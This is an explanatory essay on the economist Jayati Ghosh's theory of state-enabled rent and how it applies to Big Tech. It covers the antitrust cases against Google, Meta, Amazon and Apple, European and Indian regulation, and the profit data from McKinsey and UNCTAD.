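# Jayati Ghosh on Big Tech concentration, data and inequality in the digital economy

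## Who is Jayati Ghosh, and what does she mean by economic rent?

Jayati Ghosh (born 1955) is an Indian development economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She argues that the world's largest corporations increasingly rely on economic rent, which is income from owning or controlling something others need, beyond what is required to keep it in use. In her account, laws and governments make much of this income possible, and its growth widens inequality and weakens democracy. One of her examples is Big Tech, meaning the largest digital companies (chiefly Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in the US, and Alibaba and Tencent in China).

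Ghosh started in sociology and moved to economics for her master's degree at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, where she later taught for 35 years. Her 1983 Cambridge doctorate was about land rent in North India, a subject she has since come back to. The biographical note in *A Life in Development Economics and Political Economy* (Ghosh and Morgan, 2022) includes macroeconomic policy, the Asian economies, gender and globalization among her fields, but not digital markets.

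She has also sat on many public bodies. *Assumptions, history and rent*, an interview by Pérez Caldentey and Torres published in the UN journal CEPAL Review in December 2025, mentions the UN's High-Level Advisory Board on Economic and Social Affairs, the Secretary-General's board on effective multilateralism, and the G20 committee on global inequality set up by South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa. Members of such bodies write jointly, and Ghosh told her interviewers that they spend too much energy arguing over phrasing, so any given sentence in a commission's report may not reflect her own view.

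### Platforms, network effects and data

A platform is a digital service through which other parties meet or trade, such as a search engine, an app store or an online marketplace. Its owner need not make any of the goods traded on it. Much of a platform's value comes from its other users. Phone owners, for example, attract app developers, whose apps attract more phone owners. Economists say a service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), an interview with the Greek economist and former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, describes how drivers who use Google Maps improve it for the drivers behind them by alerting it to traffic jams.

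*The Intelligent Corporation*, by the Indian organisation IT for Change, explains the platform business partly through Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that relates a network's value to its number of users. The usual version counts possible pairs of users. Ten users make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the users more than quadruples the connections. The rule surely overstates the gain, because most people only ever contact a few others. Still, a newcomer with no users is at a serious disadvantage, even if its software is better. The Chicago economist Luigi Zingales, in *Regulating Big Tech* (2022), describes digital markets as prone to "tipping", in which the rest of the market tends to follow once one firm pulls far enough ahead.

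Unlike oil, data are not used up when someone uses them. Google, a bus company, a city planner and a rival map service can all use the same record of last Friday's traffic at the same time. Economists call such goods non-rival. Social Europe's *Intellectual monopoly capitalism* applies the idea to knowledge in general, which top companies have appropriated as private capital although many could share it. Non-rivalry doesn't settle who ought to have access to data, since collecting data costs money and some personal data should not circulate at all. It does mean that when a company earns a lot from data that others cannot get, someone has usually created the shortage, through law or by restricting access.

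### From scarce land to power over the state

Ghosh sets out the theory most fully in the Robert Heilbroner Lecture, which she gave at the New School for Social Research in New York on 29 April 2025. The socialist magazine Monthly Review published it that September as *Power, Control, Inequality, and Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*, and Janata Weekly in India reprinted it.

Ghosh begins with David Ricardo, the English economist of the early nineteenth century, for whom rent came from differences between pieces of land. If three fields yield 10, 8 and 6 tonnes of wheat for the same outlay, and a town needs all 24, the price has to cover costs on the worst field, or nobody would farm it. At that price the best field yields 4 tonnes more than its costs and the middle one 2, and tenants competing for good land pay those surpluses to the landlords as rent. The worst field pays no rent.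 If the town needs only 18 tonnes, the worst field goes out of use and rent on the best falls to 2. Ricardo found the same pattern within a single field, where each extra dose of labour and capital adds less than the one before. Economists call this differential rent. The surplus comes from scarcity, and the landlord's ownership only determines who gets it.

Karl Marx added absolute rent, which legal title to the land does create. The owner of the worst field has no reason to lend it for free, and can keep it out of use until the price of wheat covers the farmer's costs plus a payment to the owner. Varoufakis (2026) summarises Marx's own, more involved derivation in *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*. Farming uses more labour relative to machinery than industry does, so under Marx's labour theory of value its products are worth more than their cost plus an average profit.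 Owning the land lets the landowner take the difference. Anyone who rejects the labour theory of value will also reject this derivation.

Ghosh does not rely on absolute rent, which she grants runs into difficulties even in agriculture. She keeps the simpler idea that exclusive ownership can extract more than scarcity alone would allow. In an interview with Pérez Caldentey and Torres, she said she is "happy to be a magpie" among schools of economics. She also contrasted Ricardo's focus on scarcity with Marx's focus on control, and traced this contrast to her doctorate. She had found that landlords in colonial and independent North India could collect a surplus because the state had given them property rights, whether or not land was scarce. Custom and the relative bargaining power of landlord and tenant also affected the rent.

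Marx described landlords who exploit an existing property right. Ghosh adds that large corporations can also get such rights rewritten, and she counts the resulting income as rent. Her clearest case is intellectual property. The US tightened patent and copyright rules that were already among the strictest in the world, then exported them through trade agreements, beginning with the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement. Companies could then own knowledge in more places and on stronger terms because governments had changed the rules, not because anything had become scarcer. She treats finance and taxation similarly, though weak taxes let companies keep rents that other rules have already generated. In an interview, she also cited the special economic zones, often tailor-made, that multinationals press governments to create.

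Ghosh herself notes a difficulty with calling rent "enabled by the state", which is that all private property depends on the state, so all rent and ordinary profit do too. She replies that some rents come from specific legal and regulatory acts beyond the basic recognition of property. That seems right, but the distinction works best where one can name the rule and estimate the income without it. With a drug patent, one can watch what happens to the price when the patent expires. Network effects are harder to test this way because no law created them. Ghosh accepts that economies of scale and network effects are powerful barriers in some industries, but says that legal barriers are "possibly even more significant". This is easier to believe of drug companies than of social networks.

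Ghosh calls the result rent-mutant capitalism, in which the drive for rents, enabled by the state, outweighs the pursuit of ordinary profit. The New School's *Heilbroner Lecture* announcement distinguished this from two older ideas. "Rentier capitalism" centres on financial returns, while "rent-seeking" describes private spending that aims to sway government decisions and adds nothing to productive capacity. Ghosh's concept includes both, but she makes the larger claim that the form of capitalism itself has changed. She expects such an economy to invest and innovate less, and supports this with figures on the profits of the world's largest companies. Her 1988 article on North Indian rents described some forces that pushed rents up and others that pushed them down. She has since grown gloomier and doubts that enough of the forces pushing rents down remain.

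### What a $3 fee would show

In *Firing a Warning Shot across Big Tech's Bows*, a December 2020 article for The Hindu that the website MacroScan reprinted, Ghosh criticised the 30% commission that Apple and Google charged in their app stores. How much of such a fee is rent depends partly on the store's costs. Suppose a customer pays $10 for an app, of which the store keeps $3 and the developer gets $7. If the store spends $1 on processing the payment, checking the app and delivering the download, the remaining $2 may be rent.

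The $2 may also repay earlier investment. The company had to build the store and the phone's operating system before it sold anything, and investors who took that risk could have put their money elsewhere. If a fair share of those costs, with a normal return, comes to $1.50 per sale, the rent is 50 cents, and if it comes to $2, there is no rent. It also matters what another store would charge to reach the same phones, and how long the $2 has lasted. An inventor often earns well for a few years until imitators arrive. A surplus that imitators never compete away looks much more like rent, provided one can say what keeps them out.

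If the $2 remains after all that, its source still matters. If the next-best store needs the full $3 just to break even, the surplus is rent in Ricardo's sense, because this store is like a more fertile field. If rivals could do the job for $1 but the phone's maker keeps them off the device, the surplus is closer to Marx's absolute rent. And if the company has lobbied for a law against getting round the lock, some of the $2 belongs to Ghosh's third step. We can't tell from the fee alone which of these applies, or who pays it. Ghosh wrote that consumers end up paying the commission, which is true to the extent that developers would charge less without it. If the app would cost $10 anyway, the developer bears the loss.

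### Technofeudalism and its critics

Ghosh says her idea is close in some respects to technofeudalism, Varoufakis's term for an order in which Big Tech has replaced markets and profits with private domains and rents. His argument is based on "cloud capital", his name for networked machines that learn a user's habits, gain the user's trust and then steer the user's choices. When Amazon's assistant Alexa recommends a bicycle and the user buys it, Amazon takes up to 40% of the price, though it had no part in making the bicycle. Varoufakis calls this cut "cloud rent" and, like Ghosh, derives his concept from Marx's absolute rent. He denies that Amazon's site is a market, since buyers and sellers meet there only when an algorithm matches them, and he compares it to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. Users also add posts, ratings and reviews for no pay, and each contribution makes it harder for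 them to leave.

Ghosh objects that this is too narrow, since drug patents and commodity speculation also yield rents without an algorithm steering anyone. Varoufakis also locates the source of power mainly in the machine, while Ghosh locates it mainly in the law. They seem to differ over data too. Varoufakis rejects the view that data are the new land. If they were, he argues, a law giving people full property rights over their own data would dissolve the system, and he doesn't think it would. Ghosh wrote in 2020 that data had become the biggest source of revenue and profit for many of these companies.

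Some Marxists think the feudal comparison is a mistake. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, attributes much of its appeal to shock value. In a passage that Varoufakis quotes, Morozov argues that it is easy to treat Google as "a regular capitalist firm" once one accepts that it produces search results as commodities, with massive capital investment. Platforms also compete for users, as TikTok and Instagram do, and another critic, Henry Snow, points out that users often leave platforms.

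Varoufakis concedes the investment, which he puts in the trillions of dollars. He replies that search results are not commodities, because Google gives them away, and that platforms compete in an older way, by locking users in and hardly at all by cutting prices. The first point is weak, because Google sells the advertising beside those results. The second is more persuasive, though a user who can leave easily is not much like a serf. Varoufakis himself accepts that rents and profits are hard to separate in practice, and that whether to call the result capitalism is a matter of judgement.

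Most of this doesn't apply to Ghosh, who still calls the system capitalism and says only that people are not "fully technofeudal serfs yet". The point about investment does, however. She told Pérez Caldentey and Torres that rent-driven capitalism is inherently less dynamic, and companies that pour trillions into new machines don't fit that claim well. She could reply that her evidence concerns whole economies, which can be sluggish on average even when a few companies invest heavily. She could add that a company may spend enormous sums on a system that latecomers cannot afford to copy, then collect rent by charging for access to it. Big Tech may therefore collect rent despite its heavy spending, but that spending does count against any simple picture of these companies as idle landlords.

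It is hard to say how far Ghosh would take this argument, because in the lecture she expressly leaves digital technology and data to "Varoufakis and others". Her closest remark is that "Big Data", like the drug industry, relies on private control of knowledge and shows some of the highest excess profits. She discusses the companies themselves in other writing, but in the Hindu article, which is more than four years older, she writes of monopoly and market power and never uses the word rent. There she comes closest to discussing power over the state in her account of India. She describes a cosy relationship between the American platforms and the ruling party, looser standards of fact-checking and privacy that suit the powerful, and a country with more than 400 million WhatsApp users that still had no privacy law.

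## How do the largest digital firms keep their power, and can antitrust law curb it?

Ghosh published her Hindu article on 15 December 2020, days after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and most US states sued Facebook (now Meta). The Department of Justice had sued Google in October. In MacroScan's reprint of the article, she wrote that "the day of reckoning" might finally have arrived for the big digital companies, and that many legal experts thought the cases "very solid". She took most of her examples from these lawsuits and from a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, so they were accusations at the time. Courts have since confirmed some of them but have not ruled on several others.

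### How the companies hold on to their users

Many people never change the search engine that comes with their phone or browser. Google made deals to be the default, and the resulting searches gave it records of what people looked for and clicked on. Google uses these records to improve its results and sell more advertising, which pays for more deals. A rival that receives few searches lacks both the records and the money. Ghosh also repeated the charge that Google favours its own content in search results.

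Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion two years later. The FTC's complaint quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote, "It is better to buy than compete". Ghosh thought the sellers cared less about the price than about what Facebook could do if they refused. Instagram's founder, Kevin Systrom, had asked an investor whether Zuckerberg would "go into destroy mode".

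Facebook could make such a threat because it controlled access to its own users. It offered young apps and websites tools such as the "like" button, which promoted them to Facebook's users and let Facebook collect data on what those users did elsewhere. If an app grew into a possible rival, Facebook withdrew access. Suppose an app is worth $1 billion with access to Facebook's users and $300 million without it. Founders who expect to lose access if they refuse to sell are better off accepting any offer above $300 million. Cutting off access and buying rivals therefore reinforce each other, and a regulator who looks only at the purchase price will miss part of the pressure on founders to sell.

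Amazon runs a marketplace and also sells on it. According to the House report, Amazon calls the other sellers "internal competitors", keeps them from contacting shoppers directly and often limits their sales on other platforms. The European Commission charged in November 2020 that Amazon used these sellers' data to gain an unfair advantage over them. If a seller tries ten products and only two sell well, Amazon can see which two and offer its own versions without bearing the cost of the eight that failed.

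Ghosh complained that Apple favours its own apps and leaves developers few other ways to reach customers, which makes the 30% app-store commission hard to avoid. She also accused all these companies of hoarding data. WhatsApp and Facebook had weakened their earlier privacy promises through long, complicated notices that most users never read. In a competitive market some users would leave over this, so worse privacy can be a kind of price increase even when the service is free. She worried about political manipulation and government surveillance too, harms that even a broad definition of price doesn't capture.

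### Break-ups, and what they would leave undone

The remedy under discussion in 2020 was to break up the companies, for example by making Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Ghosh compared this to the break-up of the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s. A separately owned Instagram would have to compete with Facebook for users, whereas a fine lets a company keep the business it bought and leaves it with the same reasons to protect that business.

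Ghosh called the lawsuits "only one step" and also wanted more regulation, because the companies had kinds of power besides market power. Her reasoning makes sense, since three separate companies could each collect as much personal data as they do under one owner, and might try harder to if they competed for the same advertisers.

Ghosh's argument for Indian regulation starts from the size of the market. India had roughly a fifth of WhatsApp's users worldwide and about 270 million Facebook accounts, more than any other country. Amazon had around a third of online retail, about as much as Flipkart, which Walmart had recently bought. Google dominated search, and most smartphones ran its Android system. Facebook and Google were also working with Reliance Jio, Mukesh Ambani's telecom company, on a single gateway for Indians to get news, entertainment and groceries. *The gilded age of digital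 monopolies*, on paranjoy.in, pointed out that both had invested in Jio and criticised the Indian government for going "rather soft" on them.

An American break-up of Facebook would not have affected a partnership like this. Ghosh therefore called for antitrust regulation and "public control over digital companies", including Indian ones. She did not define public control, which could mean anything from stricter licences to state ownership. She also did not explain why a government she accused of a cosy relationship with the platforms would use such control well. An independent regulator might, but India would have to create one that the ruling party could not pressure.

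### Google lost in court and kept its businesses

The experts were right that the search case was strong, at least on whether Google broke the law. After a trial in 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised the US markets for general search and search text ads. The Department of Justice put Google's share of US search queries at about 90%. Mehta's reasoning, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), is close to Ghosh's account of default deals. He found that the contracts, even when they did not demand exclusivity, shut rivals out in practice and denied them the scale they needed to improve. Google paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to Vaheesan's *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026). Vaheesan works for the Open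 Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side. Mehta did reject some states' claim that Google had illegally favoured its own services.

The government then asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser at once, and Android later if competition had not recovered after five years. In September 2025 he refused both requests. He banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share part of its search index and its data on users' clicks with qualified rivals. Google must also supply them with search results for five years while they build their own systems. In the first year a rival may use these results for up to 40% of its queries. Google may still pay to be the default, as long as the deal isn't exclusive and lasts no more than a year.

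Sharing the click data directly addresses the loop Ghosh described, since Mehta called such data the "raw material" that Google uses to improve its search. Letting Google keep paying for default placement is harder to defend. Mehta feared that a ban would hurt phone makers and small browser developers who depend on the money. Vaheesan's reply that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without it is surely right, but it doesn't cover the small browsers. A ban that exempted small developers would have met most of Mehta's concern. State enforcers have asked the appeals court for a ban, warning that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported.

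On Chrome, Mehta wanted stronger evidence that illegal conduct had kept Google on top. He found that good search results, steady innovation and a well-known brand had also played an important part. This matters for Ghosh's larger argument because, if Google would have kept much of its lead lawfully, some of its profit is a return on a better product rather than income from the illegal contracts. Mehta did not calculate how much of the profit came from those contracts.

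Google is appealing against the monopoly finding itself. In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), it argues that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The case is still unresolved six years after the government sued. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear it as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

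The government brought a second case in January 2023, over the software that places advertisements on other companies' websites, and it went much the same way. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use DFP, its tool for managing ad space, if they wanted access to AdX, its advertising exchange. DFP came from DoubleClick, one of more than 260 companies that Google bought between 2001 and 2020, by the House committee's count, which Vaheesan cites. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reported that in September 2026 Brinkema declined to order a sale and instead imposed rules on Google's conduct. The government has not ruled out an appeal.

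### Meta won because the market had changed

The experts' optimism seems much less justified in the Meta case, where Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company in November 2025. The FTC had sued under a provision that only lets courts stop current or imminent violations, so Boasberg required it to prove that Meta had a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one in 2012. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which it limited to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the tiny MeWe. Meta argued that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

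By the time of the trial, Meta's description was more accurate. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). They spent most of the rest watching short videos from strangers. Boasberg also considered what people did when they lost access to an app. After India banned TikTok in 2020, use of Facebook and Instagram there rose far more than in a statistical model of a similar country without the ban. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, people turned to TikTok and YouTube more than to Snapchat. Boasberg therefore included TikTok and YouTube in the market, which made Meta's share too small for a monopoly.

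Boasberg therefore never decided whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp had harmed competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) attributes this partly to the FTC's choice of law. Under the Clayton Act, which covers anti-competitive acquisitions, the agency would not have had to prove a monopoly. The accusation that Facebook cut off rival apps never reached trial, because Boasberg dismissed it in 2021 on the grounds that Facebook had lifted the restrictions in 2018. The emails that Ghosh quoted are still good evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted, but no court has ruled on how the purchases affected users.

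The purchase may have harmed users even though TikTok competes with Instagram today, because an independent Instagram might have given them another choice for the whole decade. Still, the timing is a problem for anyone who relies on antitrust, since the FTC had reviewed both deals when they happened and let them through. Its case then became harder as it waited and the market changed.

The ruling also bears on how to identify rent. The FTC had pointed to Meta's long record of high profits as a sign of monopoly power. Boasberg answered that efficiency, good management or heavy investment in technology could explain the profits, and that the FTC hadn't shown Meta to be much more profitable than other successful tech companies. That comparison would not persuade Ghosh, who could reply that those companies collect rents too. But she would need a different benchmark and some way to rule out Boasberg's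 other explanations.

The FTC announced an appeal on 20 January 2026, and in October it was still asking the appeals court to revive the case. Observers expect the agency to struggle, according to *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (Koenig, 2026). Much of Boasberg's decision consists of findings of fact, which appeals judges usually overturn only for clear error.

### Amazon and Apple

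No US court has yet decided the FTC's main case against Amazon, filed in 2023. The trial should begin in late March 2027, though the two sides were still arguing over the date in October 2026, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. Sellers complain that Amazon's fees and policies have got worse since the FTC sued, according to *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026). In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed another suit, alleging that Amazon had secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion.

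Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, challenged Apple's commission in a private suit. In 2021 the trial judge declined to call Apple a monopolist, but ordered it to let developers point customers to other ways of paying. Apple then charged a commission on those outside payments too. A developer who avoids a $3 fee on a $10 app gains little if Apple collects nearly as much when the customer pays elsewhere. The courts held Apple in contempt, and Apple argues that they should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. The dispute is now before the Supreme Court, where 32 states and the District of Columbia are backing Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

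Orders about a company's conduct are much easier to get from a judge than break-ups. Their main weakness, as the Apple dispute illustrates, is that somebody has to keep checking whether the company has found a way round them.

### Europe and India write rules in advance

European authorities have gone further than American courts on some of the same conduct. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a fine of about €2.4 billion on Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The fine rested on a theory close to the one Mehta rejected. The European Commission settled its Amazon case in December 2022 without finding that the company had broken the law. In the settlement, Amazon promised not to use sellers' private data to compete with them.

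The EU also passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022, which sets rules for the largest platforms in advance, so regulators do not have to prove a monopoly in every case. Ghosh wanted regulation that went beyond lawsuits, and the act comes much closer to that. In April 2025 the Commission used it to fine Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

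India has moved in the same direction more slowly. Its competition authority fined Google about ₹1,338 crore (roughly $160 million) in 2022 for abusing Android's position. In November 2024 it fined Meta ₹213 crore over a WhatsApp update that made users accept data sharing with other Meta companies. That comes to about five rupees, or six US cents, for each of the 400 million users Ghosh counted. The authority also barred WhatsApp for five years from sharing the data for advertising. This ban could have cost Meta far more than the fine, but an appeals tribunal lifted it in November 2025 while keeping the fine.

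In 2023 India's Parliament passed the privacy law that Ghosh had found missing, but the government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, noted in *Highly concentrated digital markets put consumers at risk* that the government also published a draft Digital Competition Act in 2024, modelled on the EU's approach. The draft supports Ghosh's view that ordinary antitrust was not enough, though India would still have to enact and enforce it against companies such as Jio.

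### Would break-ups hurt users, and can one country order them?

Some economists object that these services are useful because they are large. Breaking the companies up would "destroy their ability to deliver benefits to economies and consumers", according to Inquirer's *How to tame Big Tech*, a newspaper commentary. If a court split Facebook's users among five separate networks, many people would lose touch with friends or have to join several.

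Few of the actual proposals would do this. Selling Instagram would leave Facebook's network intact, and the law can require separate networks to connect their users, as it does with phone companies. Mehta's data-sharing order is similarly meant to give rivals some of the benefits of Google's scale without dividing its search engine. The objection is stronger against selling Chrome, which relies on Google's engineers and infrastructure. Mehta called such a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky".

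The Inquirer commentary also compares the platforms with central banks, some of which were once private. Governments judged it too dangerous to leave the creation of money to one private owner, but dividing the job among several would have fragmented the monetary system. The comparison is an argument against break-ups, but also a fairly good one for the public control that Ghosh wanted.

National law may also be too weak for global companies. Mehta's decision gives some support to this worry. He refused to order the sale of Chrome partly because most of its users live outside the US, while the case concerned only American markets. If the companies' home courts think a break-up reaches too far abroad, it is hard to see who else could order one, since a country like India could hardly make Meta sell WhatsApp worldwide.

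Countries can still control what a company does on their own territory, as India showed when it banned TikTok. UNCTAD counted 153 government actions to restore competition in digital markets in 2024, up from 14 in 2020. But most came from Europe and Asia, while authorities in Africa and Latin America lacked staff and data. A small country that acts alone also risks losing the service, which would hurt its citizens much more than the company. Joint enforcement would help, but it requires governments to share evidence and agree on what they want.

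### Rising concentration, and the test of AI

Six years of lawsuits have not obviously made the largest companies smaller. UNCTAD reported in July 2025 that the five largest digital multinationals had raised their combined share of sales from 21% in 2017 to 48% in 2025, and their share of assets from 17% to 35%. When it announced the figures, UNCTAD did not name the five or define the wider group of companies used to calculate the percentages, so these shouldn't be read as shares of the whole digital economy.

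The rise fits Ghosh's account, but it doesn't prove monopoly. Amazon sells mostly goods and computing power, while Google sells mostly advertising. If both grow faster than smaller digital companies, their combined share rises even if each faces strong competition in its own markets. Mehta and Boasberg both had to define a market before they could rule on monopoly, and UNCTAD's figure is calculated without defining one.

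Ghosh wrote the article two years before ChatGPT appeared and did not discuss AI in it, but UNCTAD makes a similar argument about AI. It argues that the tech giants control the chips, cloud computing, skilled staff and data needed to build generative AI, and that Microsoft and Google have strengthened their position through partnerships with start-ups such as OpenAI. UNCTAD overstates the tech giants' control of chips, since Nvidia, the leading designer, doesn't run a large consumer platform. Its claim about cloud computing is stronger, because Amazon and Google have both invested in the AI company Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so they gain when it grows, even where its products compete with theirs.

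On the other hand, new AI companies have become serious rivals to Google faster than any search engine did. Generative AI played a key part in Mehta's choice of milder remedies, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025). Developers can also download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and run them on whatever hardware they can get, which makes it harder for any one company to charge a lot for access to a model.

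Prices for a given level of AI performance have also fallen quickly, which is some evidence against rent but does not rule it out. If the cost of answering a thousand questions drops from $10 to $1 while the price drops from $12 to $2, customers pay 83% less, yet the seller's markup over cost rises from 20% to 100%. Competition between models may also just shift profit to the companies that own the data centres or decide which assistant comes with a phone. Mehta's ban on exclusive deals for Gemini covers the phones, so regulators have acted on default placement for AI while the market is still open, which they failed to do with search. His order does not stop the large cloud companies from buying stakes in the start-ups that depend on them.

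## Do digital monopolies widen inequality within and between countries?

Ghosh thinks they do, though she treats digital companies as one case among several. In her Heilbroner Lecture, which Janata Weekly reprinted, she argues that control over markets and laws lets large companies collect rents at the expense of workers, smaller companies and poorer regions. She says these rents go to the owners of the largest companies, who use their wealth to influence governments, which then write laws that produce more rent.

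The circle in which monopoly rents create wealth, and wealth buys political influence that protects the rents, can break at several points. A company's high profits may come from being good at what it does. Some of its rent may go to well-paid engineers or to people saving for a pension, and its lobbying may fail. Most of Ghosh's figures concern the profits of big companies, so they are mainly evidence of whether rents exist and how large they are. She offers much less evidence that wealth brings political influence. She cites the investor Peter Thiel's 2009 argument that freedom and democracy were no longer compatible, but his opinion doesn't show that money changed any law. Her account of how the US exported its patent rules through trade agreements is better evidence.

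### The profits of the 4,000 largest companies

Ghosh draws on *Working hard for the money*, a 2023 McKinsey Quarterly study of the world's 4,000 largest listed companies by revenue, excluding banks, insurers and real estate. The study compares yearly averages for 2005–2009 and 2015–2019. In Ghosh's table, the US share of profits rose from 49.5% to 76.5%, while Europe's fell from 33.6% to 21.1% and that of all other countries fell from 16.9% to 2.2%. The 500 largest companies increased their share of profits from 82% to 97%, although their share of revenue fell from 61% to 60%. Ghosh concludes that higher sales alone do not explain their gains.

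Her "US" row covers North America, which makes little difference. More importantly, she labels the figures only "profits", while McKinsey Quarterly measured economic profit, which is what remains after a company covers the cost of its capital. Suppose a company uses $1 billion of capital and earns $100 million. If its investors could expect 8% elsewhere for a similar risk, the capital costs $80 million a year and the economic profit is $20 million.

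Using economic profit helps Ghosh's argument in one way. It subtracts the cost of capital, which is roughly what it takes to keep investors' money in a company, so it is closer to rent than ordinary profit is. But companies that earn less than their cost of capital have negative economic profit, which makes shares of the total misleading. If three companies have economic profits of +90, +30 and -20, the total is 100 and the first company's share is 90%, although it made only 75% of the 120 in gains. If the third company's loss grew to 30, the first company's share would rise to 100% even if its own profit stayed the same.

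McKinsey's *Shrinking profit pools* puts the 4,000 companies' combined economic profit at $612 billion a year in the first period and $297 billion in the second. The top 500 therefore made about $500 billion a year at first and about $290 billion later. Ghosh writes of the largest firms' ability to "rake in more profits", but by this measure they made about two-fifths less. Their share of the total rose because the other 3,500 companies' profit fell much more steeply, from roughly $110 billion a year to $8.3 billion, or less than $2.4 million each.

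Much of the fall came from energy and materials companies, which suffered from low commodity prices. The regional figures exclude these companies, and without them total economic profit rose by 26%, from $432 billion to $545 billion. Comparing the two sets of totals suggests that energy and materials went from a gain of about $180 billion a year to a loss of about $250 billion. This decline has little to do with monopoly, but it reduced the total from which McKinsey calculated the top 500's share.

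American companies pulled ahead, but the 2% left for the rest of the world doesn't show that they took other companies' profits. Companies outside North America and Europe increased their revenue by 3.2% a year after inflation, the same rate as North American companies, and their average profit margin rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. Over ten years, those rates imply that their operating profit grew by about 55%, compared with about 75% in North America. Their economic profit fell because they used capital less efficiently and its cost rose from 6.9% to 7.6%. Conglomerates, which are common in Latin America and parts of Asia, lost $49 billion of economic profit, while the region as a whole lost $61 billion.

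### How much of the gain was digital?

Technology and media companies accounted for $79 billion of North America's gain in economic profit, or about 39%. Advanced industry added $52 billion, drugs and medical technology $26 billion, air and travel $22 billion, and consumer goods $15 billion. The digital share may be somewhat higher than 39%, since McKinsey seems to count chipmakers as advanced industry. Ghosh quotes this breakdown, which fits her view that rents extend well beyond digital companies. It also makes the rise in the American share a poor measure of what Big Tech gained.

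Big Tech plays a larger role in more recent figures. McKinsey's *Global economic profit bounces back to an all-time high* extends the data to 2024, but it selects companies by market value instead of revenue, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Economic profit recovered to about $1.2 trillion a year in 2020–2024, 50% more than in 2005–2009. Seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) added $247 billion to the yearly total. Other companies in the US and Canada, outside energy and materials, added $165 billion. The seven therefore produced about 60% of the combined gain, although Tesla is mainly a carmaker.

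The seven companies earned an average of 41% on their invested capital, compared with 10% for other companies. McKinsey reports that their economic profit grew by 840% while their invested capital grew by 852%, so each dollar of capital earned about as much economic profit as before. Imitators did not compete this profit away as the companies expanded, which is some evidence that something protects them. The 41% is probably overstated, because companies usually write off research spending at once instead of counting it as capital.

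### UNCTAD's surplus profits

UNCTAD's *Trade and Development Report 2017* tries to measure rents more directly, using the accounts of listed nonfinancial companies in 56 countries from 1995 to 2015. UNCTAD found the median return on assets for each sector in each of three periods, then calculated what every company would have made at that return. Surplus profit is the amount by which actual profits exceed this benchmark.

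UNCTAD counts as surplus any profit above what a company would earn at its sector's median return on assets. If the median is 6%, a company that makes $1 billion on $10 billion of assets has a surplus of $400 million, or 40% of its profit. For the 100 most valuable companies as a group, UNCTAD found that the surplus share of profit rose from 16% in 1995–2000 to 30% in 2001–2008 and 40% in 2009–2015. For all the companies UNCTAD studied together, the share rose from 4% to 19% and then 23% over the same periods.

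However, the benchmark depends on the median return in the giant's sector. If weaker companies have a bad few years and the median drops to 4%, the giant's benchmark profit falls to $400 million. Its surplus rises to $600 million, or 60% of its profit, even though its total profit hasn't changed. UNCTAD describes a split between a few strong companies and a growing number of weak ones, so part of the increase may come from the weak companies' poor results. The same doubt applies to McKinsey's 3,500 smaller companies.

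UNCTAD also reports that the 100 most valuable companies were worth 31 times as much as the bottom 2,000 in the database in 1995, and 7,000 times as much by 2015. The top 100 surely did not become more than 200 times as powerful. Many more companies had listed their shares by 2015, and the bottom 2,000 of a longer list tend to be smaller.

Ghosh reads the gradual increase as a sign that the surpluses "were already indeed rents" and not temporary. In the report, UNCTAD is more careful, saying that the growth of the surplus matters more than its size and that some of it may reward innovation. A separate UNCTAD policy brief goes further, calling the surpluses "due largely to rentierist profit strategies rather than productive investment". The figures don't establish that, because a group can keep a large surplus for twenty years while companies enter and leave it, each enjoying a few good years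 before competitors catch up. Ranking companies by market value makes this more likely, since investors pay more for companies that are doing well. To identify lasting rents, one would have to follow the same companies over time and find out what kept their rivals away.

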